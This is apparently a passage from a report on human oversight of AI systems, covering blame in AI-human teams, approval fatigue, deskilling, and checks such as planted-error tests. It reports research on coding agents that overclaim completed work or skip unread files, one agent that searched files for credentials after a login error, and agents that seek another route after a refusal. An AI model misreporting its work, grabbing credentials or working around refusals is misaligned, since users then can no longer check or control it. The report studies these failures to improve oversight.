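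### Who feels responsible for a bad outcome

Treating an AI as a partner might weaken scrutiny even without raising trust, because people may feel less responsible for shared work. People often blame others for shared failures, and software can't dispute the blame.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite in four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that processed loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was a human employee, and the other was either a second person or an AI system. The story didn't show which of them had caused the mistake. Participants rated the first employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, imagining either themselves or someone else in that position.

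| Mistake | Employee judged | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Serious misconduct (study 2) | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Irresponsible lending (study 3) | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |

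People took 7 to 10 points more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate was an AI system rather than a person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, since participants saw the AI as less free than a person to choose its actions. How much of a mind they attributed to the AI did not explain the effect.

This counts against the claim that people treat an AI teammate as someone to share the blame with, as they would a human colleague. It does not show that "teammate" is a harmless word, because every AI system in these studies was a teammate, with no tool for comparison. People might take even more responsibility for a mistake made with a spreadsheet. If the explanation is right, the effect could fade when a company persuades users that its product makes its own decisions, because they may then see it as more autonomous and hold themselves less responsible.

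Feeling responsible after a failure also differs from checking beforehand. Participants imagined a mistake that had already happened, and they had no files to check. An official may feel guilty about a wrongful refusal because she signed it without reading it. The result is also troubling, since participants accepted blame for something they had no reason to think they had caused. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that participants blamed themselves.

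A better test of the word "teammate" would give two groups the same AI output containing errors, call the system a teammate in one group and a tool in the other, and count the errors each group catches. The companion-framing experiment came closer to this than the bank scenarios and found no significant overall effect on how often people followed the system.

### What months of use could change

These experiments were short. Half of the participants in the flood-barrier study finished within about 12 minutes, and those in the study by Kadambi and colleagues had 18 brief exchanges with a chatbot that kept changing. Someone who uses the same chatbot at work every day may come to treat it quite differently.

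The effects of warmth could fade with use. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost most of their advantage in engagement over time. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, more frequent users of companion apps took less of ChatGPT's advice, although they attributed more consciousness to it. Experience may have made them more cautious, or cautious people may be more drawn to such apps, and we can't tell which from a single survey.

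Warmth could also matter more over time, as errors accumulate. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which people were slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes. A user may keep relying on a likeable chatbot after it gets two dates wrong, when she would have stopped relying on a plain program. An experiment in which the system never visibly fails can't detect this effect.

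When researchers decide how much each participant uses a system, they also miss differences in how much people would choose to use it. At home or at work, people can spend more time with a chatbot they like and ask it about more things. If its record is good, they may become complacent sooner, even if warmth doesn't affect how they treat any single answer. They may also bring it more personal problems, and the warm models lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness.

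Short experiments can also miss small effects. Suppose a warm tone raises the share of wrong answers that people accept from 50% to 53%. Researchers would need more than 4,000 independent decisions about wrong answers in each group to detect this reliably. Millions of chatbot users make that many decisions very quickly, but normally nobody records which answers were wrong.

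## Supervising an agent while working with it

A chatbot user mainly has to judge answers, while someone who works with an agent also has to set a goal for many steps of work, grant permissions and decide when to step in. Most research on how people do this comes from software development, where agents are already part of daily work. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

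### What the user has to know at each point

Suppose a housing adviser asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in her charity's client list, then email a reminder to every tenant whose lease ends within two months.

The adviser's instruction leaves a decision open. Two entries for "Maria Lopez" at different addresses could be one client who has moved or two clients with the same name. A human assistant would probably ask which, but the agent may decide without asking, so the adviser has to notice what she left unsaid. This is difficult even for specialists. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews in which developers said they could not always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed.

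The agent then asks for permission to run a script. The adviser needs to know which files the script would change and whether she could undo the changes, but the request may show only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, points out that such requests show the command but not its effects. Approving a short, routine-looking command can authorise whatever the script contains.

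While the agent works, she has to notice when a step departs from what she wanted. She also has to know whether it is safe to stop the agent, because an interruption could leave the list partly merged. Refusing a step may not be enough to prevent what she objects to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal.

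Finally, the agent reports that it has merged 40 duplicates and sent 25 reminders. To check this report, the adviser needs a rough idea of how many duplicates there were, a copy of the old list and access to the sent emails. The new list may look tidy even if the agent kept the older phone number from every pair.

The adviser may go through these points several times. If a merge is wrong, she has to go back to her instructions and then review the list again. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents and compared their work with an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. That model has five stages: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park and colleagues needed seven, including waiting, fixing things by hand and updating the written guidance that the agent will use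 next time.

### User and overseer at once

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that today's agents undermine the oversight on which the agents' safety depends. They base their conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" on four premises: the user has to do two jobs at once, the agent produces more material than she can read, constant requests for approval wear down her attention, and long use of automation erodes the skills she needs to judge the work.

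The first premise is true of the adviser, who wants the reminders out by noon but is also the person who should hold them back if something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about this kind of work. Of these, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey cannot show whether the double role made them miss errors.

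Combining the roles also helps because the user knows what she wanted, an advantage that Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss much. In the survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A separate safety officer would not know that the agent had merged two clients called Maria Lopez, but would probably be quicker to notice that the script was sending client data to an outside service. The double role therefore seems most harmful when the danger lies outside the user's task.

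### More material than anyone can read

An agent can produce plans, reasoning, commands and changed files faster than a person can read them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

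Drawing on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues write that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" of what it would do instead of reading everything.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found that after an agent finished, developers used the plan for its work as a substitute for checking what it had done. Reading a plan beforehand is good practice, but using it this way is worrying because a plan written before the work cannot show where the agent departed from it.

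The evidence that developers believed agents would follow the plan is weaker, though. One said he just looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between, but he also said that only the end result mattered. Dhanorkar and colleagues take the effort developers put into drafting plans as further evidence of this belief, but developers can draft a plan carefully and still check whether the agent followed it. Other participants complained that agents went off on tangents, and one read and approved every line of code.

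The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is why they rarely watched the agents in real time. Nobody counted the errors that got through. The study is good evidence that capable people take this shortcut, but it doesn't show how common the shortcut is or how much damage it does.

The same developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is the hardest of these shortcuts to defend, because users check least when they are least able to notice an error. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems right for a throwaway prototype.

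### How often people approve

Approval fatigue occurs when people have to approve so much that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The best data on it come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier, instead of the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for that change.

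Users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates don't by themselves show that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, but they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they read plans more carefully for dangers.

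In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

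Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who approve requests quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Still, fatigue cannot fully explain the low refusal rates, because testers refused only 17% when they had just started. Many may never have read the requests closely, or may not have understood them.

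The classifier does less well on real cases. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from its employees' sessions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it let 17% of them through. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who actually reviews every action.

People who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about past incidents didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to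 make people careless. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavier users hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

### Fewer approvals: neglect or better use of attention?

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. According to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

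Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* attributes the change to trust. Anthropic's original report, reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is more careful. It notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving as alternatives to trust. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been comfortable with agents from the start.

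The rise in interruptions is also easy to over-interpret, because some of the extra interruptions may be replacing refusals. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one, but once approvals are switched off, the user has to interrupt it.

Reviewing fewer of an agent's requests can improve oversight. Suppose the adviser has ten minutes a day for an agent that makes 200 requests. If she reviews them all, she has three seconds for each, which is too little to understand a script. If only ten involve something she can't undo, she can approve the rest automatically and spend a minute on each of the ten. She then oversees the agent better, provided she has chosen the right ten and checks the result afterwards.

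Many developers seem to do at least part of this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what the agent could access. But those who gave their agents more freedom were no more likely to use such safeguards, and more often approved actions without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. If people were generally moving from approving steps to monitoring outcomes, the developers who delegate most would probably have better safeguards than the rest.

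Monitoring outcomes also works only for errors that show up in the outcome while there is still time to repair them. The adviser can restore her client list from a copy, but she can't take back an email once it has been sent. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent ran into a login error and began searching files for other credentials it could use. The finished code might have looked perfect, and a user who checked only the code would never have learned of the search.

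### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper the EDPS quotes on why checking a superior machine is hard, also described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when intervention matters most.

The adviser used to merge client records by hand, and she knew that the oldest entries listed the start of a lease while the newer ones listed the end. After a year with the agent, she may have forgotten this because she no longer opens the records. A less capable agent would have kept her in practice, but this one handles ordinary entries well and leaves her only the unusual ones, which require that knowledge.

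Three losses are involved here, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is losing track of the particular piece of work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took a long time in code that an agent had written. The developer still knew how to program but was unfamiliar with that code. Someone could repair this loss by reading the code, but that would use up some of the time the agent had saved.

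Other users never acquire the skill. Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go.

The third loss, the decline of a skill that someone once had, is what people usually mean by deskilling, and it is the hardest to demonstrate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on reduced vigilance and critical thinking, and what they call initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. Researchers measured that connectivity while people were using the model, so it does not show whether they had become less able to write without it. Brain-recording studies also tend to have few participants, since researchers have to record each person individually.

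A convincing study would test how well people work without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it. Any such study of agents would have to cover a short period for now. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had used agents for a median of 12 months, so nobody can yet know how ten years of use will affect a programmer's skills. About half of these developers (51%) said they sometimes worked without an agent to practise a skill or understand a problem deeply, which may slow any decline.

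Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect supervision to remain demanding, but it is not evidence that skills decline. They also point to a growing number of people who report that their own abilities or attention have suffered. Such reports deserve some caution because people can misjudge how AI affects their work. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, when they had taken 19% longer.

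The evidence that oversight harms the overseer is therefore strongest for attention within a working session. The worry that it also erodes skills over several years is reasonable and is backed by an old, respected theory, but there is too little direct evidence for it so far.

### Why an agent's report is weak evidence

A user who hasn't followed the work will often judge it by the agent's closing report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. A claim that went beyond the records may still be true.

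In a session from the same collection, a user complained about missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had changed the program but had not established that the change worked.

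*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave 12 models review tasks that required reading every file in a folder, and asked them to report how they had done the work. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. The table covers all 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 366 |
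| Missed files and admitted it | 152 |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 |

Even if all 366 agents in the first row claimed a complete review, only 366 of the 775 claims, or 47%, were true. The proportion would differ for other tasks and would probably be much higher for a folder with three files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. Much of that difference presumably comes from the unread files rather than the false claim, but the claim gives the user a reason not to look for what is missing.

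Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few cases, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%, but an overseer has good reason to check claims of completion first.

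Human colleagues exaggerate too, but they usually remember what they did and, unlike an agent, have to answer for what they say about it. An agent's training may also have favoured reports that sound successful. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that could make this worse, though they do not show that it has happened. If developers treated users' approvals as a sign of good work and trained on them, approvals by tired users would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

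An agent has one advantage over a colleague: software can record everything it does. Anthropic's classifier uses this record and is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier became worse at recognising actions that went too far. A human overseer can likewise read the records first and the agent's report afterwards.

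| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | Which files the agent opened and which commands it ran | Whether the commands had the intended effect |
| Tests | Whether the work behaves correctly in the cases tested | Other cases, and changes made after the test |
| Comparison of files before and after | What the agent added, altered or deleted | Data that it read or sent elsewhere |
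| Direct check of the result | Whether the thing the user wanted has happened | Side effects elsewhere |

Each kind of evidence can mislead a user who reads too much into it. In *AgentSWE*, one agent reported that its finished program worked on both trial cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The adviser's log may show 25 emails without showing that they went to the right tenants. She can check by opening a few in the sent folder and comparing the names with the leases, which takes a minute or two and does not rely on the agent's account of its work.

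## What helps users oversee, and how to test that they can

The adviser can check her agent's reminders in a minute or two by opening a few sent emails, but few checks are that quick. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for over-reliance into two groups: those that encourage users to weigh the evidence for themselves, and those that help users understand the system and how reliable it is. Both mainly support epistemic access, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. An employer can also strengthen self-control and intentions by changing the job, for example by paying for careful work or adding a second reviewer.

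Any of these measures can also make people reject more right answers, so a trial should report under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

### Notices and warnings

Article 50 of the AI Act requires a notice that the user is talking to AI, but this adds little to the understanding she needs to oversee the system. A general warning that the system can make mistakes is slightly more useful.

Trials of such warnings have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a reminder to verify a language model's answers, among other measures. The reminder reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, according to Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). But *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, the German research centre TRR 318's summary of its own study, reports that calls for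 scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it. Participants classified images with the help of AI advice, which the researchers deliberately made worse during the experiment.

Perhaps the difference arises because a reminder to verify gives people something to do, while a call for distrust only makes them warier of everything. Warnings may also work better when they are specific. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text explaining that a system did worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance.

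### AI literacy training

Training also aims to give users epistemic access, and Puppart and Aru tested a very short form of training. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students, aged 18 or 19, to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

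Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected 37% of the right ones, compared with 19%, a significant difference. Overall, they made the right choice about whether to use the recommendation on 57% of puzzles, compared with 62.5% for the other group. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise, so they don't show that such texts are useless. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier study in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

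A longer, more practical course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils predicted whether a request to a chatbot would work, judged the answer and revised the request. Two days later, these pupils and a control group, 116 in all, solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a request for each problem, and half of the suggested requests left out important information.

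Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right, and their final scores were modestly higher. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A test after two days also cannot show whether the habits last.

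Self-rating questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether training worked. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 versus 51.4 points). But in the French study, pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. The Estonian students who read the longer text also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT but used it no better.

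Training may also not be enough to help users catch some errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which researchers put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, into each of 300 medical cases. On average, six language models accepted and elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their outputs, and in 44% when the instructions warned against it. A doctor who knows that models make things up could still miss such an error, because the output fits the case she entered. The researchers tested only the models, so how often doctors would miss such errors is unknown.

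### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

An explanation should give the user something to check, but a fluent one can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

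| What the participant saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| All three | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But the best choice depends on how accurate the model is. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, explanations alone would lead to more right decisions than sources alone whenever the model erred on fewer than about a quarter of questions, because explanations make people accept more answers.

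Sources can also help only those who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't open any. People who click may be more careful anyway, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. More worryingly, participants still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time after opening a source, even though the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

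Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues did not vary this deliberately, and there were only three such explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. The results suggest that many people overlook plain contradictions and that software could help by highlighting them.

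*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), however, cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance if people could digest them easily. This is compatible with the results above if an explanation helps by making the answer easier to check. Unlike a paragraph that merely sounds knowledgeable, the two population figures do that, because anyone can compare them.

### Judging before seeing the answer

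Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation should support self-control, because they can't simply accept it. Deciding first also gives them their own view to compare with the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more readily if they saw its decision before forming their own. But in the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged first were no better protected against wrong recommendations.

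Slowing people down may also make them more suspicious without making them more discerning. Puppart and Aru found that students who spent longer on recommendations accepted fewer of them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. These are only correlations, since nobody told the students how long to take.

Judging first also takes time. If the housing adviser has to summarise every lease before she sees the chatbot's summary, the chatbot saves her no time. An office could instead require staff to judge first on one file in twenty, which would also show how well they decide without the software.

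### Payment for careful work

Payment can strengthen an overseer's intentions, but much depends on what the employer pays for. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a rational user who earns γ for a right decision, loses β for a wrong one and bears a cost of λ if she works out the answer herself. She accepts the AI's answer if

*P*(AI is right) ≥ *P*(she is right) − λ/(γ + β)

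Suppose a user earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would need an extra penny (λ) to make solving the problem herself worth the effort. She then does best to accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than hers. A bonus for correctly solving the problem herself removes this distortion if it equals λ divided by her chance of success. If she is right 80% of the time, the bonus should be 1.25 pence.

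Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with the help of an AI system. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The other two earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for right answers they had chosen to work out themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3-pence bonus on every image, and the other could earn 6 pence, but only on images where the AI was unsure.

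| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Final answer right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced reliance but barely changed accuracy. Many participants cheated by choosing to solve an image themselves and then submitting the AI's answer. Both bonuses also made people rely less on the AI for images where it outperformed humans.

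The one-point gain from the targeted bonus is best treated as unproven. The paper reports a standardised difference of 0.09 with a *t*-value of 5.04. With 60 people per group, though, a difference that small would normally give a *t*-value of about 0.5, which is far from significant. The targeted-bonus group also worked more slowly and got about 15 answers right per person, one fewer than the group without a bonus.

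None of these bonuses specifically rewarded catching errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment for right answers combined with immediate feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study with a model that was usually wrong, in which payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%. People without AI got 27% right, so payment did not make up for the harm done by the advice. An employer who paid for errors caught would also have to deduct something for right recommendations rejected, because otherwise the officers who rejected the most recommendations would earn the most.

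### A second human

A colleague can support self-control and good intentions, because people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) studied ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other. Each student solved programming problems for 17 minutes in each of three settings: alone with an AI assistant, with a partner while each used their own assistant, and with a partner and one shared assistant.

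| | Alone | Partner, personal AI | Partner, shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for understanding AI suggestions (1–7) | 2.80 | 2.60 | 6.05 |
| Share of code written by AI | 23.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| AI suggestions used or discussed | 83.1% | 45.0% | 67.2% |

Students felt much more responsible when they shared the assistant with a partner, who could see their requests. One said that being watched made them want to understand the code before copying it. But when partners had personal assistants, they used just as little AI-written code, even though they felt no more responsible than they did alone. A greater sense of responsibility therefore can't be the only reason they copied less. Perhaps they needed the AI less because they could talk to a partner.

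The estimate for students working alone is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4% to 67%. One pair still took 56% of its code from the AI. Most importantly, Daryanto and colleagues measured how much AI output students used, but not how many of its errors they caught, so a student who rejected good code along with bad would look as careful as one who rejected only the bad code.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people miss the same errors. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But suppose a quarter of the errors are so plausible that neither would ever notice them, and each person catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% alone, but together they catch only 72%. If either can reject a recommendation, false rejections also increase, for example from 5% with one person to nearly 10% with two. Two reviewers who discuss their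 disagreements could avoid some of these, but the discussion takes more time.

### Fewer human-like cues

Removing a chatbot's human-like cues might help epistemic access if it stopped users from assuming that the model shares their goals or would admit to guessing. In the experiments on tone, a plain assistant changed as many minds as a warm one, so there is little reason to expect a large effect. A better reason for developers not to train a model for warmth alone is that doing so can make its answers less accurate.

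A chatbot can also remind users that it isn't human. Remini, a chatbot that helps friends and relatives share memories in a group chat, does this with playful remarks about enjoying its virtual garden. According to *Remini* (2025), one user nevertheless described it as "a mutual friend". The researchers did not test the effect of these reminders separately. Like the notice under Article 50, reminders like these don't tell users which answers are wrong.

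### Testing an overseer with planted errors

Whichever measures an office adopts, it can plant errors to test whether its officers catch them. It could take 200 old claims for which it knows the right decision and attach a wrong recommendation to 20 of them. The wrong recommendations should resemble mistakes the model makes. Officers review the claims on their usual screen and time limit, without knowing which recommendations are wrong.

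The office then records the shares of wrong and right recommendations she rejects, how many of her replacement decisions are wrong, and how long she takes per case. The time matters because her detection rate at ten minutes per case is weak evidence of how many errors she would catch in a job that allows five.

Researchers have already done something similar with radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but an employer who relied on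 it instead of a test would have greatly overestimated these experts.

A planted-error test can overstate how well an officer catches errors in her ordinary work. If one in ten recommendations in the test is wrong, she has more reason to stay alert than in a job where one in fifty is. A test with 20 errors at the lower rate would require her to review 1,000 files, which would take 83 hours at five minutes each. The office could instead spread the planted errors over several months of ordinary work, but it would have to keep any resulting decisions from reaching a claimant.

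The office should repeat the test after each model update, since an update can introduce new weaknesses. It can first run the new version on old claims to see where it fails, then plant errors of that kind in the test.

### How much a small test can show

Suppose the officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. Her detection rate in the test is 60%, but she might have done better or worse with 20 other errors. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

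[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, this gives (0.696 ± 0.235)/1.192, or roughly 39% to 78%. If she had caught 60 of 100 errors, the interval would be 50% to 69%, and with 240 of 400 it would be 55% to 65%.

Whether the small test is good enough depends on the question. In the arithmetic of review, an officer who wrongly rejects 5% of right recommendations improves on a model with a 10% error rate if she catches more than about 11% of its errors. Even the bottom of the test's interval is well above 11%. If the model's error rate is 2%, she has to catch more than 61% of its errors, and the test can't show whether she does.

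Small tests also don't reliably show change. If an officer catches 12 of 20 errors before an update and 8 of 20 after it, the drop could easily be due to chance. An office with ten officers can combine their results to see whether the team has got worse, but it would still know little about each person.

### Checklists or experiments

Inspectors could rely on such tests or on checklists, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes as two ends of a range. A checklist would turn Article 14 into items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are quick to use and familiar from other audits, but every item could be in place while the overseer catches no problems. A complete checklist would also be hard to write, since one could keep adding items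 about skills, shift lengths and job design.

Researchers could test oversight by observing overseers at work and measuring whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override decisions correctly. They could also compare different designs of the screen or the job. This provides empirical evidence, but it requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, often several studies, and decisions about when to repeat them. The results may not apply to another workplace.

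Both approaches are harder to apply where people disagree about what counts as an error, as they do about fairness. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company can justify it afterwards. Small companies might also avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

They suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. This saves money but would miss an office with excellent paperwork whose officers approve everything. Running a small planted-error test for every high-risk use, and a larger study where the result is unclear, would catch such an office. The small test would be much cheaper than a research study because it only has to establish whether these particular people catch errors, not why.

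### The EDPS checklist

The checklist the EDPS published in May 2026 shows how much a good list can achieve. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not meant for formal compliance checks. The table separates items an office could satisfy just by writing a document from items that require it to do something more.

| Area | A document would be enough | The office has to act |
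|---|---|---|
| Governance | Roles, responsibilities, escalation procedure | |
| Training | | Courses on the system's limits, ethics and bias; exercises with known failures |
| Accountability | Review of the oversight procedure after an update | Search for causes after a failure; decision logs; lessons added to training |
| Engagement | Choice of performance indicators | Measuring oversight's effect on decisions; reports to management; refresher courses for top managers |
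| Explainability | | Plain-language summaries, traceable reasons, confidence scores |
| Four eyes | Rules for settling disagreements | Independent second review of high-stakes decisions; record of how often reviewers agree |
| Feedback | | Accessible appeals; use of feedback to improve the system |
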